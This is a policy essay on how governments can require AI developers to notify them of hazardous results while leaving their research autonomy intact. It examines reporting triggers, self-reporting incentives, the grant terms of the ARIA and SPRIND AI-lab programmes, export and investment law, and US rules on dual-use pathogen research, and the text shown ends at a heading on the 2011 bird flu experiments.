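# Government Agencies, Autonomous AI Developers and the Duty to Notify

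## What it means to give a developer autonomy and still require notice

A notification duty is an obligation to tell a public body that something has happened or is about to happen. Governments use such duties in pathogen research, aviation and, more recently, artificial intelligence, where they want to know about hazardous work without directing it. The main appeal of the duty is that it does not by itself require anyone's permission. A developer can keep its research autonomy, meaning the freedom to choose its questions, methods, staff and pace without an agency's prior approval. The agency still learns when the work involves a sensitive technology (one that a state lists or describes as needing special attention because of its military, security or mass-casualty potential). Whether a private AI developer can have both that freedom and that duty depends on details that the term "notification"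 does not specify.

Suppose a science agency gives a new AI laboratory $50 million over five years. The laboratory chooses its own projects, but its contract requires it to tell the agency promptly about any result with weapons potential. In the second year, a team working on a model that designs industrial enzymes notices that the model is also rather good at proposing toxins, which nobody intended. The team leader thinks the result is probably a curiosity, since published methods do nearly as well. The contract's notice clause does not settle whether she must report it, whether the team would have to stop work while the agency reads her report, or what the agency could do if it objected.

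### How far the state steps in

The state can involve itself to four degrees, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens when the agency does nothing.

| Degree of involvement | What the developer must do | If the agency does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice after the fact | Report an event once it has occurred | Work never paused |
| Notice beforehand | Report a plan, then start when it likes | Work goes ahead |
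| Notice and a waiting period | Report a plan and hold off for a fixed time | Work goes ahead when the time is up |
| Prior approval | Apply and hold off until the agency consents | Work does not start |

A developer that only has to give notice after the fact can still choose what to research. California's 2025 law on frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time) imposes this kind of duty. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

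Advance notice demands a bit more, because a laboratory has to know what it is about to do. A laboratory can meet that demand fairly easily for a large training run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for governing frontier AI, describes such runs as expensive, lengthy and heavily planned, so sharing a risk assessment with government would add little work. The enzyme team would have had trouble giving advance notice because it had no plan to disclose.

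A waiting period takes away some of a developer's control over pace, and the number of days matters a good deal. A draft United States executive order in May 2026 would have given the government access to new models 90 days before launch, while some companies insisted on 14, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*. A company can plan around two weeks, but three months could decide which of two rivals releases first.

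Research autonomy ends when a developer needs prior approval. In *The Permit Power Revisited*, Ruhl and Biber (2014) describe how a legislature prohibits an activity by statute and then lets an agency authorise it on terms the agency sets. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) defends this approach for frontier AI, modelled on the rules for aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. An aircraft maker needs one approval for the design and another to manufacture copies of it, and a reactor needs a construction permit and later an operating licence. Under the same approach, AI developers would have to argue that a model is safe to release before they begin to develop it.

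The line between notification and permission therefore falls between a waiting period and prior approval. When a waiting period runs out, the developer can proceed even if the agency has been too overworked to respond, whereas the same agency could hold up a permit applicant indefinitely. A draft federal bill from Anthropic, developer of the Claude models, stays well on the notification side. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises its terms: developers would report major incidents to the Department of Commerce, but the department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage. The executive order that President Trump eventually signed in June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026),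 provides for voluntary government access and specifies that its provisions on frontier models may not be read as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

In practice, the line is less clear than in the table. An agency that can restart the waiting period whenever it wants more information nearly has a veto. A later version of *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) distinguishes specific permits, which an agency tailors to one applicant after studying the case, from general permits, which allow a whole category of activity in advance. A laboratory with a generous general permit may therefore be freer than one that must give notice and wait. A government can also move from one degree to the next over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes starting with advance notice of training runs, moving to mandatory risk assessments as the dangers grow, and perhaps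 ending with approval of particular runs.

### Why the developer answers, and when

An agency needs some hold over a developer before it can expect a notice at all. The agency in the hypothetical has money: it can withhold next year's payment. That works while the laboratory needs the grant, and rather badly once private investors offer ten times as much. (Money can also turn notice into approval by the back door, if the laboratory learns that certain letters cost it its funding.)

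A statute binds even developers who want nothing from the state, but it covers only what its drafters thought of and applies only within the state's jurisdiction. An agency that buys from a developer can write reporting terms into the contract, but the developer can walk away, and the relationship can fail for unrelated reasons. ITPro mentions, for example, Anthropic's break with the Pentagon over military uses of its AI. The remaining option is a voluntary agreement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a one-page example in which six AI companies promised the White House internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. Such an agreement can be in place within days, but it binds a company only for about as long as the company finds it useful.

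The agency also has to say what makes a notification due. That fact is the trigger, and AI rules mostly use four kinds.

- Computation. A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations used in training, such as the 10^26 in California's law. It misses risky models that need less. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, whose latest models fell below California's line although the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the United States government office that tests frontier models, had found them far easier to hijack than similar American ones.
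- Capability. A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as give substantial help with a biological weapon. Developers already set such thresholds for themselves in documents known as safety frameworks. This trigger misses any ability that nobody tested for.
- Incident. A theft, an accident or a loss of control makes the notice due. It misses dangerous work that has not gone wrong yet.
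- Transfer of technology. The developer reports a sale, an export or a change of hands. It misses whatever stays in the building.

That last omission is larger than it sounds. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies can use their most capable systems internally, often with fewer safeguards than customers would get and with access to the company's own code and training runs.

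In the enzyme case, only a capability trigger would require notice of the result, because the model is small, nothing has gone wrong and nothing has left the laboratory. Even that trigger works only because somebody happened to look.

### Who decides that the duty applies

The team leader decides whether the toxin result has "weapons potential", and would rather continue the enzyme work. This is self-classification, in which the party that owes the notification also judges whether the facts trigger it. It is very common, and often results from a vague term rather than an explicit rule. Kwon and Casper note that the state laws in California and New York use the term "extensively" for internal use without defining it, and that under the European Union's rules the provider determines which changes to a model are "material" enough to require a new assessment.

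An information gap underlies self-classification. When a model is released publicly, regulators can learn about it from user reports, outside analysis and press coverage. They have none of these sources for a model in internal use, so they cannot find out for themselves that it exists or what it can do. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular because oversight requires information that only oversight could compel. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it comes in.

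Giving an agency the power to classify models does not ensure that it learns of them. Under the June 2026 executive order, the director of the National Security Agency determines which models count as "covered frontier models". But developers submit their models voluntarily, so the director can classify only the ones they choose to submit.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) makes a respectable case for letting developers judge. It argues that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise, and that California's law sensibly trusts them to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the same law contains no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will have to rest on media reports, whistleblower tips and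 the state attorney general's suspicions.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which first set out the "trust but verify" approach, describes a worrying precedent from the tobacco industry. Tobacco companies' own research had confirmed that smoking was harmful, yet from 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The report uses this case to show what firms did without mandated transparency, so it is weaker evidence about firms that have a duty to notify and can interpret that duty themselves. Still, it shows that those who know most about a risk will not necessarily be the first to disclose it.

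### When silence pays

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to the economic model of a state that catches only some offenders. They found that it helps in two ways: the state saves the cost of detecting people who come forward, and those people face a certain sanction in place of a gamble. A stripped-down version of the reasoning is enough here. A firm that weighs only money will report when

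c < pF

where c is the cost of reporting, p is the chance that someone discovers the firm's silence, and F is the penalty for it. The cost c takes in staff time, delay, the risk of a leak and any sanction for whatever the firm admits.

Suppose reporting costs the laboratory $400,000, the chance of discovery is 10%, and the penalty is $1 million (the maximum per violation in California). The expected penalty, pF, is then $100,000, so the laboratory doesn't report. To get it to report, the state must raise the chance of discovery above 40%, raise the penalty above $4 million, or bring the cost of reporting below $100,000.

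Governments have acted on some of these and not others. ARI's complaint about verification is, in effect, that p is low. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a report that a White House task force had declared incident reporting an obligation without specifying any enforcement mechanism or penalty. If the penalty F is zero, the inequality fails for any firm to which reporting costs anything. An Australian parliamentary committee has proposed a change that would lower c. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), it recommended barring regulators from imposing penalties on the basis of certain information that companies must hand over, while still letting them investigate independently.

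The cost of reporting, c, also includes the expected loss from whatever the agency might do once it has the notice. Suppose the laboratory sees a one-in-five chance that the agency will delay the project, at a loss of $5 million. That adds $1 million to c, bringing it to $1.4 million. If the penalty for not reporting is $1 million, the laboratory does better to keep quiet even if discovery is certain. An agency that gains the power to act on notices may therefore need heavier penalties just to keep receiving them.

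The chance of discovery also varies from case to case, and not everybody knows it. In Feess and Walzl's model in *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting*, offenders learn privately, after the act, how likely they are to be caught, and only then decide whether to come forward. If AI developers behave the same way, the notices an agency receives will over-represent events that were likely to come out anyway.

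Real firms weigh more than c, p and F. A company may report because concealment would ruin its reputation, or because it fears lawsuits, which can cost far more than a $1 million fine. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* estimates that the 1998 tobacco settlement cost the companies between $200 billion and $240 billion over its first 25 years. Some managers have a conscience, and some employees will go to the authorities whatever the managers decide, so a firm that knows this has to assume a higher p. All of these favour reporting. But the inequality also assumes the firm knows that the facts meet the trigger, and a firm can avoid finding out by not running the test, which makes reporting less likely.

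### What a notice has to lead to

Suppose the team leader does write her letter, and an official files it. The laboratory has done its duty, but it is a stretch to say that anyone has held it to account. Mark Bovens's definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) explains why. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum (a body such as a parliament, a court or an audit office). The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens had European public institutions in mind, but his definition also fits a private laboratory and an agency fairly well.

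A letter in a file supplies information and perhaps some explanation, but none of the other elements of accountability. Bovens holds that the possibility of sanctions, whether or not anyone imposes them, separates being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information". He counts bad publicity and vetoes as consequences, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman who can only expose a failure still holds officials to account if a parliament will act on the findings. An AI testing office with no power to fine anyone could hold developers to account in the same way, provided that somebody with power is willing to act on its findings.

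The chance to ask questions can also make a false account harder to sustain. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes that governments notify legislators within 72 hours of certain offensive operations in which AI systems act without human approval of each engagement. It argues that a written notice is easy to fabricate, whereas a reviewer who testifies in person has to keep a false story consistent through repeated follow-up questions. That seems right, though it assumes the questioners know enough to notice an odd answer.

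Four questions then bring out how any particular arrangement works:

1. What freedom does the developer have, and does it include the pace of the work as well as the choice of topic?
2. Which trigger makes a notification due?
3. Who decides that the facts meet it, and can anyone else check?
4. What follows the notice? The agency may be able to ask questions, impose a fine or go to court, or it may only be able to file the letter.

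## Two public funders of new AI laboratories, ARIA and SPRIND

The laboratory in the enzyme example took public money, chose its own projects and had to notify its funder promptly in writing of anything with weapons potential. Two European governments have come close to this arrangement, but without the duty to notify. In June 2025 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Britain set up to fund high-risk research, offered £18 million to found a non-profit AI laboratory. It withdrew the offer before choosing a recipient. SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, chose ten new AI teams in July 2026 and is now paying them.

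Both agencies largely let the researchers choose their research questions. Neither ARIA's contract nor SPRIND's published milestones have a separate category for dangerous discoveries. To learn of one, either government would therefore have to rely mostly on ordinary progress reports and on general laws about selling companies and exporting technology.

### The laboratory ARIA wanted

ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), was part of a £59 million programme of the same name, which aimed to make AI safe enough for uses such as critical infrastructure. The plan was to keep a frontier model inside a secure facility and use it to produce narrower AI tools, each with a mathematical guarantee of safety in its own setting. The £18 million would fund a single organisation to do all of the plan's machine-learning work between the start of 2026 and the end of 2027.

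ARIA would have given the winner considerable freedom over its research. It encouraged applicants to list many research directions and expected them to drop most as they learned what worked. Applicants proposed their own technical milestones, to be settled with ARIA's staff, and reporting was to be a "light touch" quarterly update on progress and cost. ARIA set no rules on intellectual property, but each applicant had to explain how it would handle patents, trade secrets and open release, and could argue for alternatives to ARIA's standard terms. The laboratory would have had less freedom over its schedule, because other teams in the programme depended on it. For example, it would have had to sign off their initial requirements by May 2026 and take over the maintenance of their code in late summer 2027.

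In exchange for the grant, ARIA wanted an unusual organisation. Applications could run to 50 pages, with up to 40 for nine questions about the organisation and 10 for the science. The laboratory had to be in the UK and have "world-class cybersecurity". It also needed a diverse board whose sole mission was to ensure that decisions about developing, deploying and releasing its AI served humanity and society at large. Other funders had to commit at least £3.6 million (20% of the grant), and applicants had to plan to become independent of ARIA.

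ARIA did not allow for-profit companies to be the host, or universities to host directly. It said in a footnote that it did not expect them to meet its standards for governance and security. It also asked applicants which legal form would keep future profit incentives from compromising the mission, how they would make the organisation's non-profit status as hard to change as possible, and how they would stop its inventions from leaving through a spin-off or an exclusive licence. A company that owes its shareholders a return would struggle to answer these questions convincingly.

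A company could still take part by creating an affiliated non-profit in the UK, and ARIA said it hoped leading AI companies, among others, would do so. The company and its affiliate could share a brand, staff, money and licences, but they needed separate boards and legal structures. This separation helps because the company's directors could not vote to release the affiliate's model early or to conceal a bad result. It helps less if the affiliate depends on its parent for computing power and half its researchers. ARIA evidently saw this problem, because it asked applicants how they would get enough compute and money without compromising their governance.

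The call was permissive about sharing information with governments. It required the laboratory to be flexible enough to share information with companies and government-sponsored bodies, but only where this fitted its mission. In effect, the laboratory would classify its own findings, under a board with no shareholders. Such a board would lose less from a delay than a company would, so its cost of reporting (the c in the inequality c < pF) is probably lower, although it would still be judging its own laboratory.

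### What the grant agreement would have taken back

The winner would also have needed a contract. ARIA's usual one is its *Standard Grant Funding Letter* (version 1.6, October 2024). By August 2025 ARIA had moved to version 1.7, which it used to fund a study of artificially brightened clouds (ARIA, *Marine Cloud Brightening in a complex world*, 2025). The main clauses on changes of plan, disclosure of results and national security are the same in substance in both versions. The parties can agree amendments, so a laboratory with an £18 million grant might have negotiated different terms.

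Under clause 2.2, the recipient may spend the grant only on the "Project Activities" described in a schedule to the contract, and may not change those activities without ARIA's prior written agreement. This requirement for prior approval fits poorly with ARIA's encouragement to drop most research directions along the way. If the schedule lists the directions one by one, the laboratory needs ARIA's agreement to drop each of them, whereas a paragraph describing the aim would let it do more or less what it likes within that aim. ARIA probably intended a loose description, since its drafting notes recommend leaving the recipient "operational flexibility".

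The obligation to be reasonable falls mostly on the recipient. Clause 2.3 bars the recipient from unreasonably refusing a change that ARIA wants, and ARIA makes no matching promise. After each quarterly review, ARIA may cut the grant, seek new outputs, require remedial work or move to end the agreement. The laboratory would need ARIA's consent to add a subcontractor and its approval to replace a named researcher who left. Either side can also end the agreement on 60 days' notice without giving a reason.

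These controls apply to the funded project, so a laboratory with plenty of other money could pursue separate work without asking ARIA. A laboratory with only the £18 million and the required £3.6 million would have had little money for separate work.

### What ARIA would hear, and when

Clause 12.5 of the agreement requires a recipient to take account of the National Security and Investment Act 2021 before it assigns or licenses its results to someone else. Read alone, the clause seems to impose no obligation on a laboratory that makes a dangerous discovery but does not assign or license it.

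This is too strong, given the rest of the agreement. Under clause 7.2 ARIA "will require details of all Results", which are defined to include all information, techniques, discoveries and software from the project, even if they never leave the recipient's premises. The same clause requires the recipient to let ARIA's staff visit at agreed times and talk to the researchers. Quarterly reports on programme projects costing more than £500,000 must also cover "key learning, discoveries and decisions", which smaller projects may leave out.

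The enzyme team would therefore have to tell ARIA about its toxin result. The agreement sets special deadlines for reporting many kinds of news, but not for hazardous discoveries.

| What happens | When the recipient must tell ARIA |
| --- | --- |
| The person who authorises bank details changes | As soon as known |
| Someone suspects fraud | As soon as identified |
| A takeover of the recipient is in contemplation | As soon as practicable |
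| A clinical trial participant has a life-threatening reaction | Within 5 working days |
| Somebody is about to publish results | 30 days before if practicable, and at least 48 hours before |
| The project produces a discovery, hazardous or not | In the next quarterly report, or when ARIA asks |

The clinical-trial rule shows that ARIA can require notice of a hazard when it has a particular one in mind. Some funders of pathogen research have done the same for dangerous biological results. But a machine-learning project would include the toxin result in the same report as its invoices.

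ARIA's staff would also be looking for other things when they read that report or visited the laboratory. The stated purposes of a visit are to identify intellectual property, evaluate outputs and assess progress, and the purpose of advance notice of publications is to let ARIA suggest a patent. The team leader, who thinks her result is a curiosity, could leave it out of a list of the quarter's key discoveries without feeling that she had hidden anything. A programme director who knew the field and asked her about it in person would be a better safeguard than the list. The agreement provides for that conversation, which is the part of the arrangement closest to Bovens's idea of accountability.

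Once it knew of the result, ARIA could warn the government but would not have to. It must normally keep results confidential, but clause 11.3 lets it pass necessary information to a government department under a promise of confidentiality, or disclose information where it reasonably considers that its public functions require this. ARIA could also try to redirect the project at the next review, or end it on 60 days' notice. The agreement does not let ARIA forbid publication or make the laboratory restrict access to the model, and the laboratory would still own the result after the funding ended.

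Withholding the result would breach clause 7.2. ARIA could then suspend, reduce or terminate the grant, after giving the laboratory a chance to put things right if the breach was one it could remedy. It may demand back the entire grant only in cases such as bribery, fraud or an unlawful subsidy. The penalty F is therefore mostly the money still to come, and it shrinks every quarter. If ARIA paid £18 million in eight equal instalments, a laboratory that hid something in the last quarter would risk about £2.25 million. (ARIA could also claim damages, which the agreement caps at the value of the grant, but it would have to show a loss.)

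### The National Security and Investment Act

The Act that clause 12.5 refers to lets ministers review deals that could harm national security, and impose conditions on them or block them. It came fully into force in January 2022. Its strictest rules apply to companies working in 17 areas:

- advanced materials, advanced robotics, artificial intelligence, quantum technologies and synthetic biology
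- computing hardware, cryptographic authentication, data infrastructure and communications
- civil nuclear power, energy, transport, and satellites and space
- defence, military and dual-use goods, critical suppliers to government and suppliers to the emergency services

Anyone who wants more than 25% of the shares or votes in such a company must notify the government and wait for clearance, and must do so again before passing 50% and 75%. A deal completed without clearance is void. The Act's "mandatory notification" is therefore a form of prior approval.

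The areas are also narrower than their names suggest. The AI definition covers companies that research or develop AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. A laboratory that worked only on proving theorems would probably fall outside it.

For most other deals, notice is voluntary. Section 18 lets the parties notify the government when somebody gains control of a company or an asset, including trade secrets, source code and algorithms. A licence can count as gaining control because it gives somebody a right to use the asset. Parties have an incentive to notify because ministers can otherwise call a deal in for review up to five years later, provided they act within six months of learning about it.

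In July 2025 the government proposed revising the list to include separate areas for semiconductors and critical minerals and a new one for water. The changes would affect which companies the Act covers, but the trigger would still be a change of ownership or control.

The mandatory rules would seldom have applied to the non-profit that ARIA wanted, since it would probably have had no shares to sell. The voluntary rules would have been more relevant, because an AI company that set up an affiliate and then took a licence to the affiliate's algorithms could be gaining control of an asset, as the Act defines it.

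In clause 12.5, ARIA only "encourages" recipients to notify the government of a deal that probably qualifies. As worded, the clause also only encourages them to tell ARIA about a notification. ARIA gives up any right to approve a sale abroad because it does not want to restrict commercialisation. Instead, it asks for a fee worth an extra 25% of what the foreign buyer pays.

ARIA examines a takeover of the laboratory itself more closely. The recipient must identify the proposed buyer in advance, and ARIA may suspend or end the grant if it reasonably believes that the takeover raises national security concerns. If the laboratory makes a dangerous discovery but transfers nothing, the Act does not require it to tell anyone, and only ARIA's general right to see results covers the discovery.

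### Why ARIA stopped

ARIA abandoned the selection for this laboratory before anyone signed an agreement. Applications were due on 1 October 2025, and ARIA planned to tell applicants the outcome on 17 November. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, the programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained the decision. He said that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected at the time. He now thought that many of the capabilities the laboratory was supposed to develop would soon arrive without it, and that ARIA would more likely than not have picked no winner. ARIA instead put its effort into another part of the programme, a set of open-source tools for proving that software and other systems meet their specifications.

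Dalrymple's reasons for the cancellation are unrelated to the governance design. He does not mention the exclusion of for-profit companies, the security demands or the reporting terms, so the cancellation does not show whether a laboratory on these terms would work. ARIA had paid a handful of teams to develop full proposals, but none reached the stage of having to decide whether a surprising result belonged in a quarterly report.

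The cancellation shows a limit of funding as a way to get information. ARIA has a right to results only from laboratories it funds, and if the capabilities arrive "by default", they will arrive mostly in commercial companies that have no ARIA grant.

ARIA also decided very quickly. Dalrymple says that he agreed when the chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and that the chief executive approved on a call. Under the 60-day clause, ARIA could have dropped a working laboratory nearly as fast. A laboratory that knew this would have some reason not to volunteer news that made its work look redundant or dangerous.

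### ARIA's own freedom

ARIA could move this fast because Parliament gave it unusual latitude. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 allows it to give particular weight to the potential benefits of research that carries a high risk of failure. Parliament also left ARIA outside the Freedom of Information Act, so the public cannot use that law to obtain ARIA's correspondence with a laboratory. In its standard grant letter, ARIA accepts duties under data-protection and environmental-information law but expressly leaves out freedom of information.

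This secrecy makes it easier for a laboratory to notify ARIA of a toxin result, because the laboratory need not worry that a journalist will request the notification. But it also makes it hard for outsiders to find out whether ARIA receives such notifications or what it does with them. Outsiders can see some of ARIA's other business. For example, ARIA has published the grant agreement for the cloud study, with some details removed, and the letter allows for public audit of its accounts.

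Ministers have a stronger power under the 2022 Act, which says the Secretary of State may give ARIA directions that he or she considers necessary or expedient in the interests of national security. These directions bind only ARIA, so a minister who heard about the enzyme result could make ARIA stop paying for the work, but would need some other law to stop a laboratory that had private money. The minister would usually hear about the result only if ARIA chose to pass it on.

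### SPRIND's ten teams

Unlike ARIA, which wanted a non-profit, SPRIND wanted commercial companies, and it spread its money over ten teams. SPRIND launched the effort in December 2025 with *Leapfrogging Our Way to European Sovereignty in AI* (2025), which warned that Europe risked deeper dependence on foreign technology if it did not train its own models. It aims to create three European frontier laboratories within 24 months. According to SPRIND's *Ten Teams Selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026), three teams are in Germany, two each in the United Kingdom, France and Switzerland, and one in Italy. Two of the ten are in "stealth mode", and SPRIND's challenge page, *Next Frontier AI*, does not name them. SPRIND presumably knows what these two teams are doing, but outside researchers can hardly scrutinise laboratories they cannot identify.

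The money comes in rounds, which SPRIND set out for applicants in the slides of SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI Challenge* (2026).

| Stage | Teams (at most) | Length | Funding per team (at most) | End of stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 7 months | €3 million | February 2027 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 months | €8 million | October 2027 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 months | €15.5 million | July 2028 |

A team selected for all three stages can receive €26.5 million. If SPRIND fills every place, the stages will use €124.5 million of the €125 million budget.

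SPRIND promises "radical technological freedom" on an event page for its *Next Frontier AI* initiative, but it limited what applicants could propose. It ruled out derivatives of established models, brute-force scaling as the main idea, and incremental improvements to the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Each selected team pursues its own hypothesis until the end of the stage, when a jury decides whether it should continue, change direction or stop. ARIA's contract requires permission for a change of plan, whereas SPRIND mostly lets a team spend the money and then judges the results. At least four teams will lose their funding in February 2027, and at most three will remain after October.

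SPRIND has the legal rights of a customer over the teams. SPRIND's *FAQ* (2026) explains that the agency runs its challenges as pre-commercial procurement, a European procedure by which a public body buys research and development before there is a product. The participants own their results. SPRIND can ask for a non-exclusive right to use them, which it attributes to EU state-aid law requiring the agency to get something in return for its money (SPRIND, 2026).

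SPRIND also has a licensing right meant to get inventions used. If a participant fails to use its results commercially, SPRIND may require it to license them to other parties on fair and reasonable terms, for up to three years after the agreement ends. This right appears to cover a team that shelves a model because it seems too dangerous to sell. SPRIND would be very unlikely to insist on licences in such a case, and nothing forces it to, but the rule as SPRIND presented it to applicants has no exception for hazardous results.

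### What the teams have to show

At the end of each stage, the jury examines evidence on milestones, technical reports and an updated roadmap. In Stage 1, a team must offer some proof of its idea, such as a technical report or a preprint. It must also show code or models with signs of a new way to scale or of "new emergent phenomena", and account for the resources it used. In Stage 2, it must validate or falsify those signs and find its first "technical secrets", which SPRIND expects to improve relevant measures five- to tenfold. By the end of Stage 3, it should have a working prototype, users testing its applications, and records in good enough order for large investors.

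Emergent phenomena are, roughly, abilities that appear in a model although nobody trained it for them. The enzyme model's ability with toxins would be an example. SPRIND therefore already asks its teams for information that would include dangerous unexpected abilities, but it asks for it as evidence that their work is promising. A team has much more reason to show the jury an unexpected ability that looks valuable than one that might alarm the investors, some of whom sit on the jury.

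None of the published milestones concerns hazardous abilities. The milestones indicate what SPRIND rewards, but teams may have disclosure duties that the milestones don't cover, because the binding conditions are in the call and in the contract each team signs.

SPRIND's formal reviews are also less frequent, coming seven to nine months apart, while ARIA's reports come every three months. But SPRIND's coaching programme gives it other chances to notice things.

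A team that reports bad news between reviews also has little protection. SPRIND's *Participation Agreement* for an earlier contest gave participants no right to reach the second stage, or even to require SPRIND to hold one. If the AI teams are on similar terms, a team that reported something alarming in month six would have no claim to the €8 million it had hoped to start receiving in month eight. A rational team would count part of that €8 million as a cost of reporting.

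SPRIND's influence over the laboratories will also weaken as they grow. Its slides show about €1 billion per team after the third stage, nearly forty times what the agency will have paid. From the start, each laboratory must have its effective headquarters in the EU, the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), Israel or the United Kingdom, and each team needs a European legal entity by the time SPRIND pays it. The headquarters rule covers only the company's location, so governments have to rely on general law if a foreign investor buys a large stake or the company's engineers send a model abroad.

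### Duties that apply whatever the contract says

German foreign-trade law requires some investors to notify the federal economics ministry before they buy a stake in a sensitive German company. For AI, the duty applies to buyers from outside the EU and EFTA who want at least 20% of the voting rights. It covers companies that develop AI systems that can optimise their own algorithms and automate certain activities, including cyber-attacks, impersonating people to spread disinformation, and surveillance through voice, biometric or location data.

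The buyer may not complete the deal while the ministry reviews it. If the ministry opens no investigation within two months, the law treats the deal as approved. If it does investigate, it can impose conditions or prohibit the purchase. The German rule therefore requires notice and a waiting period, whereas a British buyer's deal stays void until the government clears it.

If an American fund bought a fifth of one of SPRIND's three German teams in that €1 billion round, it might well have to notify, because a capable general-purpose model could do several of the things on the list. But lawyers could argue about whether the company "develops" such a system if it intended the model for something else. An investment in one of the two British teams would fall under the National Security and Investment Act if the team's work met one of the 17 definitions and the stake exceeded 25%. In both countries,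 the buyer is responsible for the mandatory notice. Teams elsewhere are subject to their own countries' rules.

The laboratory is responsible for its own exports. The EU's dual-use regulation (Regulation 2021/821) covers goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. A company generally needs a licence to send items on the control list out of the EU, and emailing a file to a colleague on another continent can count as an export.

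For items that are not on the list, the regulation contains a true notification duty. An exporter who knows that someone intends an item for use in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo, must tell the national authority. The authority then decides whether the export needs a licence. (The EU's AI Act has separate duties for very large models, which depend on computation and not on export.)

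This duty comes closer to the enzyme team's problem than the investment rules do, but it depends on what the recipient intends rather than what the model can do. If a team in Leipzig sent its enzyme model to a partner in Boston who wanted better detergents, the duty to notify would not apply, because nobody intends a weapon. The control list might still apply if the files contained technology for producing a listed toxin. Somebody would first have to recognise that they did, and the team leader, who is again best placed to do so, thinks the result is a curiosity.

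Open publication weakens the export rules further. The notes to the control list exempt software and technology that are already in the public domain, and SPRIND accepts open-source contributions as evidence of progress in Stage 1. A team that publishes its model early could exempt it from much of the licensing system before anyone has checked what the model can do.

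## Publicly funded research on dangerous pathogens

ARIA's grant letter applies the same terms to a hazardous discovery as to any other result. The rule is stricter for biologists in the United States who study dangerous pathogens with public money. They choose their own experiments, but they must report work in certain categories to their university or institute, which then informs the funding agency. This is the closest working precedent for the enzyme laboratory's contract. The government has rewritten the rules several times since 2012, and the latest version, from July 2026, replaces part of the notification duty with a ban.

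The early rules covered "dual-use research of concern", which is legitimate biology whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious and widespread harm. For example, a study of how a virus evades a vaccine could help someone design a vaccine or build a weapon.

### Fifteen agents and seven effects

The U.S. Government's *Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2012) set a test with three parts, which slides from NIH (the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research) lay out as a sequence. An official first asks whether the project uses any of 15 listed agents and toxins. The list includes the Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium, two forms of the smallpox virus, highly pathogenic bird flu and botulinum toxin. The official then asks whether the project aims to produce, or might reasonably be expected to produce, any of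 seven effects:

- making the agent more harmful
- defeating immunity or a vaccine without a clinical or agricultural justification
- helping the agent resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a host population more susceptible to it
- recreating a listed agent that is extinct or eradicated

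If the answer to both questions is yes, somebody must still judge whether the project meets the definition of concern. This is harder than checking a virus's name against a list, because it involves guessing what a stranger could do with the results.

At first, the funding agencies themselves looked for research of concern by reviewing proposals and progress reports. They had 60 days to tell the White House how many projects involved listed agents and 90 days to report how many of those were of concern. Scientists had no general duty to notify anyone. An agency could ask to be told about later discoveries, but only as one optional item in a project's risk-mitigation plan.

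The U.S. Government's *Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2014) took effect in September 2015. It made institutions responsible for the initial search for such research, on the grounds that they knew their own work best. The procedure had four steps.

1. The principal investigator, who leads the project, checks it against the two lists and refers any match to a review committee at the institution.
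2. The committee decides whether the project meets the definition of concern.
3. The institution notifies the funding agency within 30 days of the committee's review. If the project is of concern, it also sends a draft risk-mitigation plan within 90 days.
4. The agency reviews the plan and settles it with the institution.

A plan could change the design of the experiment, tighten security, require tests of whether existing medicines worked against the altered agent, or specify how and where to publish. If these measures were not enough, the agency could ask the scientists to remove details from a paper, classify the research, or stop paying for it. ARIA's contract provides weaker responses than these. The agency had less power over grants already under way, because if it could not amend a grant, it had to ask the institution to cooperate voluntarily.

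The government also tried to make scientists less reluctant to flag their research. It stated in the 2014 policy that the label "should not be seen as a negative categorization", and that most work of concern could go ahead and be published. Scientists therefore had little to lose by flagging their work, other than the time spent on paperwork.

However, the lists would not have covered the enzyme team's result. The only toxin on them is botulinum toxin, so new toxins proposed by a model would not have matched any entry. Institutions could extend their own reviews to unlisted work, but the federal procedure didn't apply to it.

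### The bird flu experiments of 2011

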